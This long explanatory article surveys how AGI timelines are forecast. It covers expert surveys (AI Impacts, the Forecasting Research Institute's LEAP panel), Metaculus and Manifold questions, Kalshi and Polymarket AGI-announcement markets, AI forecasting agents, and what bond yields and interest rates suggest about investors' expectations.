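Nobody has established the cause, but respondents may treat the numbers in the question as hints. Someone asked for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely must name a date even if they doubt that it will ever arrive, while someone asked how likely it is within 40 years can express that doubt by answering 50%. AI Impacts doesn't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

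This 17-year difference between the two forms of the question is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It does not explain that change, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years. Even the respondents who gave the later dates in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast.

### How Adamczewski's choices move the date

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the result depended on AI Impacts' methods. The choice between the mean and the median for combining people's probabilities matters a lot. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. A few confident people pull the mean up for early years, and a few doubters pull it down for late years.

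His own version uses the median. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he thinks the two questions are about much the same thing.

| Answers used | How they are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts' method) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL (AI Impacts' method) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
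| Both, pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's date for full automation of labor (FAOL), 2110, differs slightly from the 2116 that AI Impacts published. Pooling the answers and taking the median moves the main date from 2047, which most people quote, to 2073. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that using the median is. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years.

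If many respondents mistakenly answered the FAOL question with a date for adoption, the pooled date would be too late. But leaving FAOL out hides how differently researchers answered two very similar questions. The survey doesn't show whether 2047 or 2073 is the better summary. It gives better evidence about the direction of change, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. The dates for both milestones moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

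Adamczewski is much more confident that any summary should show how far researchers disagree. For automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance of 1% or less and another quarter gave 60% or more. The researchers may not realise how wide the range is. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

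### A panel of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and asks the same people new questions each month. The experts include economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry as well as computer scientists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In the eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a higher standard of top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

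Panelists estimated the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated the date, assuming that this happens.

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |

The 50% chance by 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which experts considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, they gave 2039 and 2065 as the years by which agreement is 25% and 75% likely. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% (not 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

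The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives. If a company kept its first AGI for internal use, the panel could not count it yet, because the definition requires a commercial product.

The panel's date of 2050 for AGI is surprisingly late compared with AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human workers, while the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as human workers. The panel also answered over a year later, after much more progress. The most likely reasons for the later date are that the institute asked a broader group of experts and worded its question differently. Because the two dates come from different surveys, they don't show that experts became more sceptical.

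Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public.

The experts also disagree widely among themselves. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post on the panel's early results, reports their forecasts of what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs. The top quarter of experts expected 50%, and the bottom quarter expected 10%.

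### Have the panelists changed their minds?

The panel has no earlier AGI forecast to compare with the 2050 date. The first question the institute repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

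Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people's answers moved by less than one level. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

In the spring, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave of agreed AGI by 2039. Some may think AI can matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. But the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, so a minority of experts who gave very high probabilities could account for much of the difference.

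### The 23% that was not a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, misreported one result. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average answer was 23%. The report said instead that experts saw a 23% chance of the scenario coming true.

These can be very different. Imagine three panelists who all expect, on average, that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid":

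- Anna is certain that AI will make moderate progress, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. She sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".
- Ben thinks the outcome will be so clear that everyone will agree. He sees a 23% chance that they will all choose "rapid".
- Carla sees a 46% chance that just over half the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects almost nobody to.

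So 23% could mean anything from no chance to nearly an even chance that most panelists will choose the scenario. It is even less informative about whether the scenario's specific predictions will come true, since panelists only had to pick the closest match.

The institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, to give the figure as an expected share of panelists. A comment on the post credits titotal, the physicist who criticized *AI 2027*'s model, with an important part in the correction. The original version had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated the "23% chance" in December 2025. The newer AGI question avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

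### Whose opinion, and from when?

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' surveys. Portfolio explains that these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Their researchers can see unreleased models and may well expect AGI sooner than researchers elsewhere do.

Including more researchers from AI companies would not change the combined date much. Suppose the survey missed a group making up 5% of all researchers, all of them certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. Adding them to the 2023 results would raise the combined chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to 52.5%, making the 50% date a year or two earlier. A reader who thinks that people at these companies know much more should give their opinions extra weight, and improving the sample would not do that. The argument against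 extra weight is that these people have more reason to believe in their employers' success.

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and many have given the subject little thought. Grace considers the forecasts rough estimates, useful mainly because policymakers would otherwise rely on unwritten guesses. The views of people who had thought hard about AI speeding up its own development would be more informative about a date such as 2027. The surveys contain little on that subject, and some of it is very old. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half thought it unlikely, and 29% thought it likely.

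The age of the answers is now a bigger problem than the choice of respondents. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it. They gave their forecasts before METR introduced its time-horizon measure, before AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and long before METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Even the panel's answers from spring 2026 came half a year before that last finding.

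Between autumn 2023 and December 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved five years closer, from 2047 to 2042. If it has kept moving at that rate, the same survey would give a date of about 2033 now, in December 2026. There is no particular reason to expect a steady rate, since the date hardly changed for six years and then moved 13 years closer. But it would be a mistake to quote 2042 as AI researchers' current forecast.

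## What do prediction markets and forecasting sites measure?

Forecasting sites and prediction markets are more current than surveys because people can change a forecast or make a trade at any time. They also avoid some of the vagueness of "AGI", since each question has written *resolution criteria*, the rules for settling it, but this means a forecast applies only to what those rules describe. For example, a well-known question about "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a large forecasting site, remains open mainly because nobody has shown a suitable system playing a video game from 1984.

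### Points, play money and real money

Metaculus forecasters compete for points and stake no money. On a question about a date, each gives a probability distribution, and the site publishes a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to The Decoder, the scoring rewards accuracy and encourages people to update their forecasts. This incentive is weak for AGI because forecasters learn their final score only when a question resolves, and the question on weakly general AI can stay open until 2200.

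Users bet play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets. A YES contract on either of those two pays $1 if the event happens, so people usually read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance. A NO contract costs roughly the remaining 85 cents and pays $1 if the event does not happen.

| Question | Site | Forecast or price | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | Median September 2027 (middle half: September 2026 to November 2029) | Around summer 2026 |
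| General AI | Metaculus | Median November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) | Around summer 2026 |
| General AI, same criteria | Manifold | Mean 2036 | April 2026 |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Spring 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% | June 2026 |

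The first two rows come from Metaculus. The Kalshi prices come from *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, two pages from Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers the contracts. The Polymarket price comes from *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on ClearMarket. All these figures predate METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

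Manifold's date for general AI is more than five years later than Metaculus's, although both sites use the same criteria. Much of that gap may arise because Manifold's date is a mean, which can be pulled later by a market range that extends to 2100, while Metaculus's is a median. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus.

Those 1,900 people chose to answer a question about AGI, and people who expect it soon may find the question more interesting. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the superforecasters on its panel to answer all its questions, and they gave 2047 for AGI. The institute defined AGI differently, so self-selection is only one possible reason for the gap.

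### Weakly general AI

Metaculus' question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020 under a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. To meet its criteria, a single software system has to do four things that the question's author thought a typical college-educated person could do easily.

| Requirement | Have AI systems met it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people | Probably |
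| Score at least 90% on a test such as Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to | Yes |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score, yes; the limit on training data, doubtful |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Not publicly |

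In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted every requirement except the Atari game as met, according to Blockchain News. He may have been too generous on the SAT requirement, because models are trained on huge amounts of internet text that almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. The question's author presumably set the limit to stop a system from memorizing the answers, and nobody seriously doubts that today's models can do school mathematics. But someone applying the limit literally could still say the requirement hasn't been met.

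The system must also be "unified", which means, for example, that it can explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game, so a company could not just attach a specialised game-playing program to a chatbot. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on NO because of the game and the "unified" requirement, when the market's probability was 29%. The Metaculus question was still open at the end of 2025.

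An AI company could probably settle the question quickly if it wanted to. The question can resolve on either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice decide by majority vote. But a company gains little by training its best model to play an old Atari game, so the median date partly reflects when forecasters expect a company to make the effort. The official date could already have passed, because it is the day the developers first publicly described the successful system.

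A system could meet the four requirements and still be unable to do most jobs. Conversely, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026 without officially counting as weakly general.

### General AI

The second Metaculus question is much harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its rules, which also require a unified system. It has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
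- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

The two written benchmarks date from around 2021 and are no longer much of an obstacle. The best models have long averaged over 90% on MMLU, although errors in its answer key make it harder to score 75% in every subject. The Turing test is harder to pass, partly because AI companies train their models to behave differently from people. A judge could expose a model by asking for something offensive that most models refuse to write, or for a calculation that no person could do so fast. A company might have to train a special model to pass.

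The model car is the clearest obstacle. Assembling its many small parts takes much finer control than the laundry folding that Erdil predicts for 2027. But a single successful demonstration is enough, and the robot does not have to be cheap, fast or reliable. The question might therefore stay open for years after an AI can do all white-collar work, or a much less capable AI could resolve it by assembling the car once.

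In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of real AGI. The market's probability was 76%, but only seven people had traded, and its creator will resolve it according to what feels like AGI.

Metaculus's other forecasts suggest that the robot task makes the predicted date for general AI much later. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians do not add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the forecasts make more sense if many people expect a machine that is far better than humans at thinking before one that can assemble a model car.

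Neither question had resolved when Metaculus published the forecasts in the table.

### How the median dates have moved

The history below combines 2023 reports by The Decoder with later snapshots of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Some snapshots are undated, so their timing is approximate.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
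| Early 2020 | About 2051 | |
| 2022 | | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| Around the end of 2024 | October 2026 | |
| Around summer 2025 | April 2027 | |
| Around summer 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Almost all of the change in these forecasts happened by 2023. The forecast date for general AI moved about 25 years closer in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues cite the shift on the two questions, from about 50 years away to about five, as part of the evidence that forecasts of the time until AGI have become much shorter under many definitions.

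Since 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved more than a year later, even though AI has improved enormously. The median forecast of January 2026 passed without the question resolving, but one missed median is only weak evidence against the forecasters. A month later, Mollick counted three of the four requirements as met. The forecasters may have judged AI's abilities fairly well but overestimated how soon anyone would demonstrate the last one.

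The median date can move later even if forecasters have not become more pessimistic, because each month without the milestone rules out some of the earlier dates. In the summer 2025 snapshot, the forecasters' 25%, 50% and 75% dates were January 2026, April 2027 and June 2030. If forecasters had learned only that the question was still open a year later, the median would have moved to about mid-2029 (assuming the probability was spread evenly between those dates). It actually moved to September 2027, so other news or new forecasters made it almost two years earlier than it would have been.

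### Will a company announce AGI?

Kalshi and Polymarket avoid the difficulty of testing for AGI by asking whether a company will announce it. Such an announcement could come without AGI, and AGI could come without an announcement. Suppose a trader thinks that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, that a company would announce it in time in 60% of those cases, and that a company has a 10% chance of announcing it falsely otherwise. The chance of an announcement is then

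0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 25%.

Suppose a second trader gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving. This trader also assumes a 60% chance of an announcement if it does arrive, but a 20% chance of a false announcement if it doesn't. That puts the overall chance of an announcement at 24%. The two traders would agree on the price even though the first thinks AGI is three times as likely as the second does.

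The rules also differ. The table includes Manifold's expired market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* because it had the loosest rule. The Polymarket wording comes from the 2025 version of the market, recorded in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

| Market | Whose statement counts | Required claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | It has attained AGI | OpenAI |
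| Kalshi, any company | A public company, or a private one with enough press coverage | The company has achieved AGI; "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count | The company, US regulatory filings or any of 19 news outlets |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | It has created an AGI | OpenAI or its representative, and a consensus of credible reporting |
| Manifold, OpenAI in 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive, "such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman" | It has achieved AGI | The market's creator |

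Under Kalshi's rule for any company, a small firm that wants attention could settle the market if at least two of the listed news outlets had covered it. This is one reason the 71% probability for any company before 2030 is so much higher than the 44% for OpenAI.

The prices for any company are also oddly flat in later years. They imply a 64% chance of an announcement by the end of 2028. If none has come by then, the chance of one during 2029 is 7/36, or 19%. If 2029 also passes without one, the chance during 2030 is 2/29, or 7%. A trader who expected AI to keep improving would normally expect that chance to rise. The traders may think a company eager to announce AGI would already have done so, or they may be paying little attention to the later contracts.

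OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested these rules. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* notes that OpenAI's launch page did not call Astra AGI. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He also gave his own view, quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there."

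A personal opinion probably does not meet Kalshi's rule, which requires an announcement by OpenAI. Polymarket's rule is less clear, because Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is an official representative but was careful not to speak for the company. A YES would have been reasonable under the old Manifold rule, which names Brockman. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still reporting bettors' expectations of what OpenAI would announce before 2027 four days after the launch, so Brockman's remarks had apparently not ended the betting.

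TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that Huang, the head of Nvidia, had also declared AGI's arrival for the second time that year. He was talking about another company's model, but Kalshi's rule requires a company to say that it has itself achieved AGI.

Traders therefore have to predict both what a company will say and how someone will interpret the words. On Polymarket, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. ClearMarket notes that the OpenAI market relies on several sources, with no stated order of priority if they conflict.

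Disputes of this kind have affected much simpler questions. *When prediction markets fail*, from the crypto venture-capital firm a16z crypto, describes a market that took over $200 million in bets on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit. The first ruling was YES, after several news organisations described his outfit as a suit, but UMA holders disputed it and the result became NO. In another case, President Trump signed the bill ending a government shutdown on 12 November, but the official website that the rules relied on showed the change a day later, so traders who had correctly chosen the 12th lost.

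Manifold depends heavily on the people who write its questions. After the creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders had to discuss which rules to use instead. One suggestion was to follow another market, on the year an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test.

### Why long-dated prices mislead

Even with perfect rules, the price of a contract that settles years from now can be far from what traders believe, because their money is tied up until then. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that an announcement will not come within four years, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A NO contract that pays $1 in four years is worth

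0.95 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.81

to this trader. If YES costs 15 cents and NO costs 85 cents, the trader thinks YES is badly overpriced but would still do better by putting the money in the other investment. The price of YES can therefore stay as high as 19 cents even if the trader believes that the chance is 5%.

The trader would buy YES only if it cost less than 0.05 / 1.04⁴, or about 4 cents. At any price between 4 and 19 cents, the best choice is not to trade at all. If the other investment earns a rate r and the contract settles in T years, the width of this range is

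1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T

dollars, whatever probability the trader has in mind. At 4% a year it grows as follows:

| Time until settlement | Range of prices at which the trader stays out |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 cents |
| 2 years | 8 cents |
| 4 years | 15 cents |
| 10 years | 32 cents |

The interest traders lose while their money is tied up explains little of Polymarket's 12% price in June 2026, because that market had only seven months left. It matters much more for Kalshi's 73% price for an announcement before 2031. If Kalshi paid no interest, a trader who put the probability anywhere from 68% to 87% would have had no reason to trade at that price.

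Some platforms do pay interest, which shrinks the range. Kalshi began paying it on both cash and open positions in late 2024, initially at about 4% a year. Polymarket introduced a similar payment in 2025, but only on selected long-term markets. If a platform pays 3% and the trader could earn 4% elsewhere, the four-year range shrinks from 15 cents to 4. Play money has a similar problem, because a Manifold user who bets on 2036 cannot use that money on questions that settle next month.

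A second distortion arises because winnings might be worth little after AGI. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of AGI by some date, but thinks that in a quarter of those cases the winnings would be useless, because of a catastrophe or because everyone had become so rich that a few more dollars did not matter. YES is then worth at most 15 cents to this trader, even before any adjustment for lost interest. This effect makes the YES price too low, whereas lost interest can keep a low YES price too high.

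Forecasting sites that award points also have this problem. Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and 168 forecasters gave a combined chance of 1%. Nobody can collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so the scoring gives people who fear it no reason to take part.

Few people trade on AGI, so mistakes in the prices go uncorrected for longer. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had attracted $78,000 by June 2026. The 2025 version reached $358,000 from about 1,000 traders. By comparison, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on a single OpenAI model release. One person can move the price a long way in a small market. A single bet of 500 units of play money cut Manifold's estimated chance of an OpenAI claim in 2025 from 23% to 15%. Someone with a strong view on AGI can bet much larger sums through bonds and shares.

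Fees further reduce the incentive to correct small errors. If a platform charges one cent per contract, a trader who thinks YES is overpriced by one cent gains nothing by selling it. This matters most for unlikely events, where one cent can be a large share of the price. Struct's record shows no fees on the 2025 Polymarket contract, however.

Kalshi's contract for any company also bars anyone with material inside information from trading. This rule protects other traders but excludes the people most likely to know whether an AI company is preparing an announcement.

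### What can AI forecasters add?

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months.

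Most of these systems are general models such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance, citing the number of viruses, the time trials and approval take, the likely low use of nasal sprays, and the lack of good data on how many people catch colds.

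This thoroughness is their main advantage. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a tournament question. Such agents could check every requirement in Metaculus's questions, compare the wording of announcement markets and look for past rulings in similar disputes. They could also forecast intermediate steps that few people have time to study, such as next year's benchmark scores.

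AI traders may improve the prices of contracts that settle soon. They are less likely to correct the price of a contract that settles in 2031, because their owners, like other traders, earn no interest while their money is tied up and may have no use for the winnings.

Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but AGI has no close precedent. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that both top human forecasters and AI systems had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The people it interviewed at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI to adopt the views of someone who expects AGI soon does not work, because the AI raises its estimates on every question about AI without reasoning through what those views would imply.

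AI forecasters have also been weaker at conditional questions, such as how likely AGI would be by 2030 if governments limited the size of training runs. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters. The weakness on conditional questions is serious for AGI forecasting because so many forecasts depend on whether companies slow down.

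Nobody has tested how well AI can forecast events decades away, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. Training a model only on old text and asking it about later events might help, if researchers could remove every trace of what happened next. The forecast about colds shows another difficulty with long-range questions. The AI's explanation for its 7% was that halving the number of colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If AGI has a good chance of arriving well before 2040, a forecast for that year has to account for how AGI might affect medicine.

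## Do interest rates and share prices imply that AGI is near?

Few people trade contracts on AGI itself, but nearly every large investor owns government bonds or shares, and the prices of both should reflect investors' expectations about AGI. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Rates have risen since but are still low, which is good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within ten years. It is much weaker evidence about whether they expect AGI soon, because they could expect it soon and still think it will change the economy slowly.

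### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

The argument concerns real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead by then. If everyone tries to save less and borrow more, rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Real rates should therefore go up whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

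Economists summarize this in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With a separate term for extinction, it is

r = ρ + δ + θg

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- δ is the yearly risk of human extinction.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption.
- θ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption even over time.

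With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% risk of extinction each year, the rate is 8%.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that when yields on inflation-linked bonds were higher in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, economic growth over the following decade or more also tended to be higher. They got similar results when they added inflation forecasts from 89 countries. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 20% a year, so the argument relies on theory for the case that matters most. The evidence on extinction comes from how individuals respond to changes in their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened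 their life expectancy.

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. In May 2026, GeekWire's *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation* put the real yield on US inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) at about 2%, below the 3% the formula gives for ordinary growth without AGI. The formula can evidently be wrong by a percentage point or more, so it can only reveal expectations that would have a large effect on rates.

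### How large would the effect be?

The figure of 21% assumes that everyone is certain of 20% growth, starting now. Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose investors see a probability p that consumption will start growing by 20% a year in five years' time, and otherwise expect 2% growth throughout. With the same values of ρ and θ, a bond that pays $1 in T years (five or more) is worth

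P = (1 − p) × e^(−0.03T) + p × e^(−0.15 − 0.21(T − 5))

and its yearly yield is −ln(P)/T.

| Chance of 20% growth from year five | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

Even a 25% chance of an economic explosion raises the 30-year yield by less than one percentage point. An extra dollar would be worth little to people whom the explosion had made very rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on its value if growth stays normal. Chow and colleagues account for this effect and still find that rates should be substantially higher if investors believed Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which at the time gave a median date of 2040 for transformative AI.

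One objection is that many other things move interest rates, such as ageing populations. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would have a much larger effect. The table suggests that this is right if investors are nearly certain of such growth, but not if they see a 10% chance of it. In this model, a one-point rise in the 10-year yield corresponds to a chance of about 16%, and ordinary economic forces can easily move yields that much.

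### What happens to yields when new AI models come out?

One way to separate AI from those other forces is to look at the days around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for releases of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It measures how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and also from 15 days before to 15 days after.

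Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result was statistically significant for the shorter window (p = 0.04) but not for the longer one (p = 0.13).

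They then split the releases using Metaculus's question on general AI. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first 17 and showed no significant change around the rest. The formula instead predicts that yields should rise when AGI seems closer.

In the simplest economic model, the average release would have lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), the first version of the study, used 15 releases and suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. The later version is more cautious, partly because the effects add up to an implausibly large change: over 30 releases, expected yearly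 growth would have fallen by a total of about 1.5 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations compatible with optimism about AI. The gains may go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their money and so push rates down. Faster growth could also improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

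Later work makes even that conclusion less certain. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added models whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. If yields were responding to the date of AGI, that difference should matter more than whether a model is open. Yields may have moved because investors care about who will profit from AI, or because the release dates coincided with other news.

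Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point in the US since 2020. Over three-day windows around 26 AI releases, their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank news explained none. They call the rise a puzzle, so there is little evidence that it reflects investors beginning to expect AGI. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026.

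### Could investors expect AGI and still accept low rates?

Interest rates depend on how much people expect to consume, and AGI might not raise consumption very quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. At that growth rate, the formula gives a real interest rate of 4.5%, which is 1.5 points above the rate for ordinary growth. The effect would be smaller if investors gave the scenario only a modest chance. An investor who agreed with these economists could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still think today's yields are about right.

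Whether growth raises interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues against treating "economic growth" as one thing. If AI mainly creates new products, people have a reason to save now to buy them later. Andrews and Farboodi mention models of this sort in which faster growth does not raise rates.

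Growth could also be fast but very unequal. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more. An earlier model of Maresca's put rates as high as 16%, and Blockworks quotes him as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

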